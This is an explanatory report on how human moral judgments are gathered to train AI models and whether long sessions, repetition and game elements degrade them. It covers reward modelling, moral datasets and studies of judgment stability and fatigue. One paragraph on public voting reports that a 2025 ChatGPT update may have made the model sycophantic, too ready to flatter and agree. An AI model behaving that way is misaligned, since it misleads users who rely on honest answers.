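# Does repetition and gamification degrade the quality of moral judgments used to train AI?

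## How moral judgments are collected to train AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from training to predict text. After this first stage, a model only continues the text it is given, and it reproduces misinformation and abuse from its training text, as the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, which trains the model to follow instructions and give some kinds of answer rather than others. Much of the material for this stage comes from people, who may pick the better of two answers or read a short story and mark the action in it as wrong.

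Moral judgment data are recorded human answers about what is right, wrong, harmful or preferable, which developers use to train or test an AI system. The people who produce these data typically decide questions such as whether a chatbot's advice to an angry tenant could hurt someone or whether a joke demeans a group, and few ever see a philosophical dilemma. They often make hundreds of these judgments, and some earn points for them. Little is known about how repetition and points affect the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, lists the effect of repetitive labeling on a person's preferences as an open question.

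### From one click to a trained model

The most common way to collect moral judgments starts with a preference comparison, in which a person picks the better of two options. Later systems followed the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT's process in enough detail to trace one judgment from start to finish.

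Suppose a user writes that a colleague steals food from the staff canteen to feed her children, and asks whether to report her. One answer suggests talking to the colleague first, while another recommends reporting her at once. A labeler ranks these answers along with a few others. The labeler is one of about forty contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI showed labelers four to nine answers at a time to collect comparisons faster, since a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent, because they all reflect one labeler's view of the same answers. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the model fitted the quirks of its examples after a single pass, so OpenAI kept the pairs from each prompt together.

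Each pair leaves a short record: the prompt, the winner and the loser. From these records developers build a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score outputs, whose scores then steer the training of another model. OpenAI took a language model, removed its last layer and made it output a single number for each answer. The Bradley–Terry formula connects these numbers to clicks. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, the probability that a person chooses A over B is the logistic function of their difference:

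$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With scores of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the difference is 1 and the probability that the labeler clicks A is about 0.73. Adding ten to both scores would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference. Training makes the recorded clicks as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})$ averaged over the pairs. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if the labeler clicked A and 1.31 if the labeler clicked B. The correction is about 2.7 times stronger after a click on B, whether the click was deliberate or a mistake.

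The last step needs no labelers. OpenAI ran the language model on about 31,000 further prompts and scored its answers with the reward model. It then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more frequent, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The labelers' earlier choices therefore affect answers to prompts that no labeler read. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the same pairs.

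The record doesn't show how long the labeler looked, how sure the labeler was, or what instructions the labeler had. Anthropic's early labelers marked the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that training reduced their marks to a win or loss. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness while collecting training data, but told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same click could mean different things at different times.

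### Labeled cases and public votes

Researchers also collect moral cases labeled with verdicts. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known collection, ETHICS, which contains more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes an action, and the label records whether it was clearly wrong. In the well-being part, people ranked situations by how pleasant they would be, and the researchers trained models on those rankings with the same logistic loss used to train reward models.

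Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the examples after passing a qualification test. Other workers then relabeled each one. For justice, duties and the short commonsense stories, an example was kept only if at least four of five relabelers agreed. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

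Filters like these protect well against carelessness. On a clear case, one careless relabeler out of five does no harm and two remove the example, so sloppy work mostly shrinks the collection and seldom adds a wrong verdict. The filters do nothing against an influence that moves all five relabelers the same way. By design, they also leave only the easy cases, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure how well a model grasps ordinary morality, and thought the collection too small to teach it. *EALM* (2023) later recast ETHICS as questions and answers for training as well as testing. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people judge 500 ETHICS items afresh and found that leading models matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of them.

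Public voting is cheaper still. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one or declare a tie. On the Moral Machine, visitors chose whom a driverless car should spare. Votes cast for other reasons can also become data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists tests for reward models, with labels that come from one person, a majority of several people, or a count of social media upvotes. Chatbot users also take part, perhaps without thinking of it as judging. According to *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update of ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together may have made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

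### Who judges, and for what reward

Crowdworkers on sites like Mechanical Turk are paid per task, so they earn more by working fast, as long as the client accepts the work. Contractors usually have a closer relationship with the developer. OpenAI screened its contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful text, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Contractors who want more work have reason to follow the client's instructions, but Lambert considers it an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. Volunteers are not paid. A ChatGPT user who rates an answer with a thumbs up or down may hope for better answers, and an Arena visitor gets to try out models. People who play games that collect judgments get points, a rank or some fun.

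None of these rewards depends directly on judging well. Rewarding good judgment would be hard, because most contested moral questions have no agreed answer to score judgments against.

### What part people still play

AI models now supply much of the feedback used in training. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares two answers against a written list of principles and picks the one that fits better. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) priced a human-labeled example at about $1.30 and an AI-generated one at one to two cents, then trained three models on each kind of data with equal budgets. Up to $1,000, the AI data matched or beat the human data every time. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 human examples, human data beat the best AI result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but did not beat it on summarization for any of them. The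 tests covered only helpfulness and summarization, and another AI model picked the winning answers, so we can conclude little from them about moral questions.

Developers still pay people for their judgments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues write in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study with two authors from Anthropic, that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training, alongside data that models generate from written specifications. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on human feedback and not very open about the details. The exact mix of human and model-generated data in the latest models is not public. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) points out that safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) also rely on human judgments. People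 also check the AI judges, so a small set of human answers can have a large influence. For *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labeled 50 comparisons per task by hand to validate their AI judge, which scored 2,048 answers for every model they trained.

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI preference data is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data are biased but have little noise. If that is right, a developer who pays a hundred times more for human judgments is paying mainly for the low bias. Long sessions or game elements would undermine that advantage if they pushed people's answers in a consistent direction.

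### Repetition, games and how answers go wrong

"Repetition" covers at least three situations. A labeler may answer many different questions in one session, answer the same question more than once, or do the work for months. A collection can involve any one of these without the others, and advice about session length doesn't help decide whether to show a labeler the same case twice.

Some repetition is unavoidable because relatively few people make a large number of judgments. OpenAI's forty contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, or about 800 rankings each if only one person handled each prompt. Lambert describes a smaller vendor contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. At $1 to $10 per judgment, that contract would buy 50,000 to 500,000 judgments. Forty people would each have to make about 40 to 400 judgments per working day to complete it.

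Gamification means adding game elements such as points, levels, leaderboards or prizes to a task that is not a game, as a language app does when it counts daily streaks. Entertainment framing means presenting a task as something to enjoy or share, with or without points, like a magazine quiz about which city suits the reader. Novelty-seeking is a behavior of the person doing the task, who chooses questions or answers because they are new, odd or amusing, as a diner might order the strangest dish on the menu out of curiosity. An entertaining site may encourage novelty-seeking, but a bored contractor filling in a plain form can do it too.

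Several different processes can then change the answers:

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | A decline in attention or effort caused by time spent on a task | A proofreader misses more typos in the third hour than in the first |
| Satisficing | Giving an answer that is merely good enough, to save effort | A shopper takes the first acceptable jam on the shelf |
| Annotator drift | A gradual change, over hours or months, in the standard by which a person labels | A teacher grows more lenient toward the bottom of the pile |
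| Desensitization | A weaker emotional reaction to something after repeated exposure to it | A new nurse flinches at wounds and a year later does not |
| Carryover effect | The influence of an earlier question on the answer to a later one | After a $900 coat, a buyer finds a $300 coat cheap |

Fatigue makes satisficing more likely, but people also satisfice on the first question. A desensitized labeler may not be tired, and a short break will not reverse the desensitization. Some changes also improve judgments. A nurse who no longer flinches at wounds may assess them better, and a labeler whose standard drifts because they now understand the instructions becomes more accurate.

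Degradation here means a change in answers, caused by the collection procedure, that makes them a worse measure of what the person would judge with attention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that training on human feedback assumes that people have a preference about the matter, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers a true signal when people disagree. Degradation is a failure of the second assumption. A person with no view on a question gives a poor answer even when rested and undistracted, so shorter sessions cannot fix that problem. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it happens most with abstract, value-laden questions.

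Random errors tend to cancel out when many answers are averaged, but directional errors remain because they push answers the same way. A common measure of consistency is the flip rate, the share of repeated questions to which the same person gives a different answer. It detects random error but can miss directional error completely. For example, a tired labeler who marks everything harmless has a flip rate of zero. Designers therefore use check items with known answers as well as repeated questions.

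### Why the question is causal

Determining whether repetition or gamification degrades judgments requires knowing what the same people would have answered under a different procedure, but most available data compare different people. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem in feedback from Claude users. They found a rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They did not attribute the rise to any particular model, partly because the mix of users who send feedback may have changed.

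A simple comparison can greatly overstate a game's effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose players of a moral quiz with points have a flip rate of 20%, and paid workers using a plain form have one of 12%. If the players would have flipped on 18% of questions with the plain form too, the game added only two of the eight percentage points, and the other six came from differences between the players and the workers. The developer gets inconsistent data either way, but the remedy differs. Removing points from the quiz would lower the flip rate by two percentage points, while recruiting other people might lower it by six.

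Long sessions filter participants, because only those who haven't quit answer the later questions. If hasty people quit early, the late answers can look better than the early ones even while every person who stays is getting worse. Comparing each person's late answers with their own early ones removes part of the problem, provided the questions come in random order. Randomly assigning people to a short or long session, or to a form with or without points, addresses the rest, as long as the designer also tracks who drops out.

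## How much moral judgments vary before anything degrades them

People change some of their moral answers from one week to the next, even when there are few questions and no game elements. Designers have to measure any harm from long sessions or points against this baseline of ordinary change.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is the extent to which it measures the right thing. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, as with a clock that is always exactly ten minutes fast.

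A tired labeler who always picks the answer on the left gives perfectly consistent but worthless judgments, as does the labeler who marks everything harmless. A developer can detect the habit of picking the left one by swapping the two answers when repeating a question, because the labeler will then choose the other answer every time. Swapping does not detect a labeler who always picks the longer answer.

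Harder questions can be more valid even if people answer them less reliably. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two political candidates described by several attributes, and also asked simple questions about the same policies and parties. About a week later, people repeated 79.5% of their candidate choices and 87 to 97% of their answers to the simple questions. Clayton and colleagues expect the candidate choices to be more valid because real decisions involve trade-offs. A developer who keeps only questions that people answer consistently will mostly keep easy ones.

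### The same kidney patients in ten sessions

The most detailed measurements come from asking people who should get a kidney when only one is available, a choice hospitals really face. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed online participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which should receive the kidney. In the smaller of their two studies, the patients differed in expected decades of life gained, number of children, drinking habits and past serious crimes. The larger study listed years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity.

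Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the smaller study and twice in the larger. To keep people from recognizing these pairs, the researchers switched the patients' sides and reordered the features. Switching sides also exposes anyone who always clicks left. The researchers added two pairs in which one patient would lose years of life through the transplant, and discarded every session in which a participant got either wrong. The results cover the people who answered at least half of the 600 questions, 19 in the smaller study and 52 in the larger.

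The researchers designed three of the six repeated pairs to be easy and three to be hard. On the easy pairs, people picked the same patient about 99% of the time. On the hard pairs in the larger study, 12 to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. In the smaller study, only one pair really divided the participants, and 10% of answers to that pair differed from the person's usual choice. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%, but the highest average for a single pair is about 14%. Some people never changed their answer to a hard pair, and others split theirs evenly. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

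Haste doesn't explain these changes well. On each hard pair in the larger study, participants took a median of eight seconds when they departed from their usual choice and six seconds when they didn't. They also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window and went back less than 2% of the time, so misclicks were probably rare. Difficulty explains the changes better. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then scored both patients with those weights. People were less consistent when the two scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and consistency. This does not prove that difficulty causes the changes, since the researchers manipulated neither difficulty nor time.

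The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 74%. When they ran the same procedure on simulated answers that followed one fixed rule without error, the models agreed on only about 88%. More than half of people's apparent disagreement with themselves therefore comes from fitting a model to so few answers.

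Repetition itself may have caused some of the changes behind the 12 to 14% figure, so even that is not a pure baseline. Participants faced up to 600 similar questions, and only 29 of the 82 recruits in the larger study answered them all. The averages pool all sessions, so they can't show whether consistency fell in the second week.

### Six dilemmas a week apart

A shorter task gives a cleaner baseline because it is unlikely to tire participants. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing one person's death. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later, they rated the same acts again with the characters renamed.

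On average, 14% of the verdicts crossed the midpoint of the scale between the two sittings. The rate ranged from 8% in the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% in the case of a visitor who could redirect poison gas toward one worker. Another 11% of verdicts moved onto or off the midpoint. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, more than half the scale, so most of the people who reversed a verdict were not just wavering around the middle. The reversals came from many participants rather than a careless few. A third of the participants reversed exactly one verdict, 16% reversed two, and only about 5% reversed more.

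Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two opposite verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. If 14% of repeated verdicts conflict and people's real views stayed fixed, at least 7% of all verdicts misstate those views, because one verdict in every conflicting pair must be wrong. The true share may be much higher, since a person can also give the wrong verdict both times.

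Answers to political questions are about as changeable. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, repeated questions within the same survey, with only a few others in between. The questions were usually choices between candidates or policies with several attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of answers changed. In similar surveys by Clayton and colleagues, none of 9,472 people reported noticing the repeat. The difference between 14% and 23% doesn't show that moral views are more stable than political ones, because the question formats differed and randomly combined attributes produce many close choices.

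### The coin-flip model

A simple model turns a flip rate into an estimate of how many answers are worthless. Suppose people have fixed views but answer a share $f$ of questions by flipping a coin. If a true share $p$ of people favor option A, the share who click A is

$$(1-f)\,p+\frac{f}{2}$$

If 70% of people favor A ($p$) and 20% click at random ($f$), 66% click A. These random errors don't fully cancel, because more people favor A to begin with, so more clicks move from A to B than from B to A. Averaging still identifies the more popular option but understates its margin, and asking more people only brings the average closer to 66% rather than 70%.

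The flip rate follows from the same assumption. Both answers to a repeated question reflect the person's view with probability $(1-f)^2$, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is a coin flip, and they disagree half the time. The flip rate $F$ is therefore

$$F=\frac{1-(1-f)^2}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=1-\sqrt{1-2F}$$

A flip rate of 10% means that about 11% of answers are coin flips. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's flip rate of 14% corresponds to about 15% of answers, a rate of 18% to 20%, and a rate of 50% to all of them.

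Boerstler and colleagues report the share of answers that depart from a person's usual choice, not a flip rate, so their percentages need a different conversion. Half of all coin flips land on the usual choice by luck, so this share is only $f/2$. The 12 to 14% on the hard pairs thus corresponds to 24 to 28% coin flips and a flip rate of 21 to 24%. Mistaking the abstract's 10 to 18% for flip rates would put the share of coin flips at 11 to 20% instead of 20 to 36%.

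| Answers that are coin flips | Answers that depart from the usual choice | Flip rate between two askings | Clicks for A if 70% favor A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5% | 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 66% |
| 28% | 14% | 24% | 64% |
| 36% | 18% | 30% | 63% |

The share of departures is also a little too low when a question is asked only a few times. Someone who answers by flipping a coin ten times will get the more frequent side 6.2 times on average, and so will seem to depart from a "usual choice" 38% of the time instead of 50%.

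A developer who knows $f$ can reverse the shrinkage by subtracting $f/2$ from the observed share and dividing by $1-f$, which turns 66% back into 70%. Clayton and colleagues derive the same correction in different notation. The correction works only if people on both sides of a question answer at random equally often. If those who favor A do so more often than those who favor B, the corrected figure will understate support for A.

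### Why real changes are not all coin flips

People's inconsistency doesn't look like the result of answering at random on a fixed share of all questions. That would make them equally inconsistent on easy and hard pairs, but in the larger kidney study they were more than ten times as inconsistent on the hard pairs. Random answers should also be quick, yet the answers that departed from people's usual choices were slow.

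The cause matters because different situations can produce the same flip rate. If everyone answers by coin toss 20% of the time, whatever the question, the flip rate is 18%, and a better procedure could in principle recover each person's view on every question. The flip rate is also 18% if 36% of the questions are exact toss-ups for the person answering, who always answers the rest the same way, but then there is no view on the toss-ups to recover. The kidney results look more like the second case, although many of the hard pairs were probably close calls rather than exact ties.

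When two options are close, a person's sense of which is better may shift slightly from moment to moment, and they may choose whichever seems better at the time. Economists call this a random utility model. People may also match their choices to their confidence, so that someone who is 70% sure of A picks A about 70% of the time. Jenke and King tested for this kind of randomness by telling participants that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and that nothing else was known. Participants then voted for four offices. Always picking A gives the best chance each time, but 45% of participants did not always pick A. Across eight experiments of this type, about half of the participants did not follow the best fixed rule.

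In either case, the mix of a person's answers contains information. Seven choices of A and three of B can mean a mild preference for A, and a correction that treats some of those answers as random would make that mild preference look strong. Clayton and colleagues accept that their correction should not be used if momentary shifts in judgment are the only reason answers change, though they doubt this is true in surveys like theirs.

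Better questions may not remove much of this variation. In four experiments, Jenke and King compared older questions from a major American election survey with improved versions, and none of the improvements significantly changed the flip rate. They conclude that randomness in people accounts for a large part of the variation. The baseline could still change with the task, because the sources they list include preoccupation and mind-wandering, which a dull task could plausibly increase.

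A baseline flip rate applies only to the set of questions it was measured on. A batch with more close calls will have a higher flip rate even if everyone is fresh and attentive. To attribute a rise to a long session or to points, a designer has to compare the same cases, or cases randomly drawn from the same pool, with and without the long session or points. The percentages from the kidney patient and trolley cases also can't simply be applied to AI preference datasets, whose inconsistency has to be measured separately.

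### Telling a change of mind from noise

A flip rate counts every change as an error, but people also change their answers because they have reconsidered. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite earlier experiments in which a strong counterargument, or a conflict with a principle the person accepted, sometimes changed a moral verdict. In those cases, the later answer better reflects what the person thinks. A developer who dismissed every labeler with a high flip rate would lose some people who reconsider.

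The best sign of a legitimate change is a reason that bears on the case. For example, a participant has changed their mind if they first favor the patient who would gain more years of life, then decide that nine years on the waiting list should count for more. A switch caused by tiredness or a patient's place on the screen is noise. People can invent reasons afterwards, so other signs are useful too. A real change of mind should last and affect similar cases. The person should have been paying attention when giving the new answer, and should stand by it after seeing both answers side by side.

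Asking people the same question three times shows whether changes in their answers last. If people who changed their answer at the second asking had changed their minds for good, almost none would change back at the third. Suppose instead that each person's answers vary at random around a fixed tendency, with probability $p$ of choosing A each time. The chance of a change between the first two askings is $2p(1-p)$, and the chance of a change followed by a change back is $p^2(1-p)+(1-p)^2p = p(1-p)$. So half of the people who change at the second asking would change back at the third, however strong their tendency.

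Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran such a third wave with 241 of their participants. The odds of a reversal between the second and third waves were about five times as high for verdicts that had already reversed once. Given the overall rates, this implies that roughly a third of the reversed verdicts reversed again, while fewer than one in ten of the others reversed. A third is closer to the rate expected from noise than to the rate expected from lasting changes, but a minority of the reversals could still be real changes.

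Participants' self-reports and test scores also suggest that most of the changes in this study were not improvements. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. They accounted for 19% of the reversals, which is a generous estimate of the share that came from reconsidering, because it includes their reversals on dilemmas they may never have reconsidered. Tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking predicted reversals weakly or not at all. However, self-reports are fallible, and one of the tests was unreliable.

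Any one person's changes are harder to classify. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney study in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with eight features per patient and 404 people who completed at least three sessions. By the same measure as before, 6 to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the pair. People again changed their answers more often on close calls. This time the researchers estimated people's weights only from unrepeated pairs, so inconsistent answers to a repeated pair could not make that pair look close.

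They then sorted people by two kinds of stability: whether they gave the same answers to repeated pairs, and whether models fitted to their separate sessions agreed. Many of the people with consistent answers relied increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, or may have worked out what they cared about. Taking a shortcut would be degradation, while working out what they cared about would be a legitimate change, and the recorded choices fit both explanations. The shortcut also passes several of the tests above, since it can last for weeks and affect every similar case. Repeated exposure may likewise make judgments permanently milder without giving anyone a reason for the change.

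Unstable people's choices were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. The gap was five points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together.

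These gaps overstate how badly the models captured people's views, because the test answers were unstable too. If 28% of a person's answers are coin flips, even a model that knows the person's view perfectly will get 14% of the test answers wrong. For the people who were unstable in both ways, models trained on one session did worse the further ahead they had to predict, in three of four comparisons. This is harder to explain by coin flips, because a constant rate of them would keep the error the same over time. Either these people's views were changing or their answers were becoming more random, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

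Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect reasons as well as choices. A developer could show people some of their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by and why. If the person gives a relevant reason, the later answer should replace the earlier one. If the person calls one answer a slip, the developer can discard it. If the person finds the options equally good, both answers are accurate and should be recorded as a tie.

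Training data should include ties because a model can otherwise learn false confidence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that light additional training brought language models closer to human choices and made them express indecision more often, but they were still undecided about the wrong cases. The paper suggests training models to match the whole distribution of human choices instead of a single answer. This requires keeping conflicting answers, which a consistency filter would discard.

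## How many judgments to ask of one person

A developer pays to recruit and train each labeler only once, so 300 judgments from one person cost less than 30 from each of ten people. But worse answers from a tired labeler could cancel the saving. Researchers have measured this risk in political and household surveys and looked for it among crowdworkers, judges and nurses, but few have studied it for moral questions.

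### Why people settle for good enough

The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the standard account of satisficing in surveys in 1991. To answer a question fully, people have to understand it, recall relevant information, combine that information into a judgment and match the judgment to one of the available answers. People satisfice when they cut this work short. *Surely Shorter is Better* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) lists Krosnick's three causes: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. A long session can reduce motivation and make each question feel harder.

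In the weak form, people think about the question but stop early. In the strong form, they don't think about it at all and pick an answer that merely looks reasonable. For training data, the direction of the resulting error matters more than the form:

| Shortcut | Form | In a moral judgment task | Error in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable answer | Weak | Choosing the first chatbot reply because nothing is wrong with it | Random if the order of replies is random, otherwise directional |
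| Agreeing with a statement | Weak | Accepting "this joke is harmful" because it sounds plausible | Directional |
| Rating everything alike | Strong | Marking twenty stories in a row "slightly wrong" | Directional, toward that rating |
| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Declaring a tie to reach the next pair | Directional, toward indecision |
| Picking at random | Strong | Clicking either side without reading | Random |

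People who satisfice also tend to rush and skip instructions. A labeler who skips the instructions may apply the everyday meaning of "harmful" instead of the developer's. But speed alone is weak evidence of satisficing, because practice also makes people faster.

### Thirty choices in a row

*The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of session length. Participants chose between two invented candidates for US president 30 times, far more than such surveys usually ask. Five of the six experiments recruited 4,921 people on Mechanical Turk for $1.25 each. The sixth recruited 1,613 people from a commercial panel whose members have less practice with surveys. Each candidate had between 4 and 20 features, always including education and party.

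The researchers assigned the features at random, so they could measure how far each one moved people's choices. Inattentive people should respond less to both. These are the results on Mechanical Turk:

| | First choice | Second choice | Thirtieth choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of education on the chance of being chosen | 18.6 points | 15.2 points | 14.0 points |
| Effect of party | 26.3 points | 23.8 points | 23.3 points |
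| Variation in choices that the two features explain | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second, too early for tiredness to be the cause. From the second choice to the thirtieth, the effects of education and party fell by only 8% and 2%, too little to distinguish from chance. Under the coin-flip model, the explained variation shrinks with the square of the share of real answers, so a fall from 7.9% to 7.5% corresponds to about 3% of real answers being replaced by coin flips. Dropout can't explain the stability, because hardly anyone on Mechanical Turk quit partway. The panel members showed the same pattern.

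However, stable effects don't prove that people thought carefully. Someone who stops reading and always picks their own party's candidate makes party look more important. The effect of education also held up, which counts against a wholesale switch to that shortcut, though some people may have switched.

*Beyond the breaking point* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) reports a second set of experiments, in which people were given more features to compare instead of more choices to make. Everyone made 15 choices between options with four main features, and the number of extra features varied from person to person. For US Senate candidates, most extras were trivial, such as the name of a famous relative. Among about 4,100 people on Mechanical Turk, sharing a candidate's party raised the chance of choosing that candidate by 19.8 percentage points with no extras. The effect never fell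 below 14.7 points, even with 35 extras. Results for 2,786 panel members were similar.

The decline was steeper in a hotel experiment with 3,307 people, where the extra details included things guests may care about, such as the material of the pillows. An ocean view was worth 17.5 points with no extra details, 14.1 with six and 8.2 with 18. The penalty for charging for internet fell from 30.3 points to 13.1. All the effects shrank by about the same proportion, as they would if the errors were random.

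Adding 18 details per room cut the main effects by more than half, while adding 28 choices between presidents cut them by less than a tenth. Part of the decline in the hotel study may be sensible, since a guest who weighs 18 more features has reason to choose by the view less often. Bansak and colleagues doubt that limits on how far a choice can move explain the decline, because people's separate ratings of each room showed the same pattern. Even so, a designer who has to save effort should probably shorten each case before reducing the number of cases.

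### Where long questionnaires go wrong

Results from ordinary questionnaires are less reassuring. Galešić and Bošnjak randomized the order of question blocks in a web survey and found that people answered questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly when they appeared later.

The largest declines come from interviews that last for hours. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) shuffled three blocks of questions in interviews of about 2.5 hours with some 5,600 people in Liberia and Malawi. When interviewers read out a fixed list of items, an extra hour made people 10 to 19% more likely to report nothing for an item. When people had to name the items themselves, it led them to name 26 to 64% fewer. Reported spending on food fell by 25%. The errors go in one direction because people forgot or skipped purchases but had no reason to invent any.

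Fatigue can also distort comparisons between groups. *Are we done yet*, an experiment in rural Ghana, randomized the order in which respondents described each household member's work. Fatigue led people to undercount work activities by 8% on average. The effect was twice as large for women as for men, and four times as large for young people as for older adults, because household lists usually put women and the young last. Similarly, a moral survey that always ended with questions about animals could make people seem less concerned about animals than they are.

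Other experiments found little or no decline. Hanson and colleagues mailed a 35-minute questionnaire to 2,000 Austrian households and a 50-minute version to another 2,000. The response rate was 38% for the short version and 34% for the long one. Of the 121 questions common to both, people skipped an average of 3.2 in the short version and 3.4 in the long one. The final section included 21 questions about personal values, which in the long version came after up to 92 additional questions, but the answers were equally varied in both versions. *Survey ordering and the measurement of welfare* likewise reports no overall effect of moving a block of questions, though some groups gave higher asset values when asked early.

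The declines seem largest where one answer saves effort. Saying "nothing" in a household interview often avoids follow-up questions, and saying "don't know" in a quiz is easier than working out the answer. *I Am So Tired! I Don't Know What to Do!*, published by the Bank of Canada, reports that moving questions about interest and inflation to the end of a survey lowered measured financial literacy by 5 to 15%, and that people said "don't know" more often. A forced choice between two candidates offers no such shortcut, because clicking either one takes the same effort.

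Skipping follow-ups on purpose can't be the whole explanation. Jeong and colleagues found similar declines within phone interviews of 30 to 40 minutes, among people who had answered the same questions many times and already knew which answers saved time. Mental strain probably contributed. But the design of a form can still push tired labelers toward one answer. Suppose labelers have to write a reason when they mark a reply harmful, but not when they mark it harmless. A tired labeler saves twenty seconds by clicking "harmless", so the data will understate harm. Asking for a reason after a random tenth of all answers, whichever way they went, removes this incentive.

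### Months of the same work

Data labeling can go on far longer than any interview. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers who labeled images for three to nine months. Some described parts of a picture, some wrote questions and answers about it, and others checked those questions and answers. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end for descriptions, and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers. By the end, checkers agreed with the majority slightly more often, and their time per item had fallen from 4.5 seconds to 3.4.

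About 7% of the workers writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions did only enough to get their work accepted. They wrote sentences generic enough to fit almost any picture, and other workers marked them as correct. A labeler who justifies every verdict with "this could hurt someone" would pass a similar check.

These results provide little evidence about tiredness within a single day. The accuracy figures track each worker's progress through all their tasks, so they mix work from the first hour of a day with work from the fifth, and workers were free to stop when they felt tired. Hata and colleagues also measured accuracy by other workers' votes, which can miss a change that affects everyone. They checked for this in two ways. New workers who voted on 15,000 items six months later reached the same majority verdict 99.3% of the time, and the researchers' verdicts on 1,000 items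 matched the majority 98.2% of the time. A developer can repeat the first check with moral questions, but the second is less useful on contested ones, where the researcher's verdict is only another opinion.

### Does tiredness change moral verdicts?

Fatigue might make people's moral judgments noisier, or it might bias them in one direction. An influential theory in moral psychology predicts a bias, because it holds that approving of harm for a greater good takes deliberate reasoning, while rejecting it comes from a quick emotional reaction. People who are less able to deliberate should therefore reject such harm more often.

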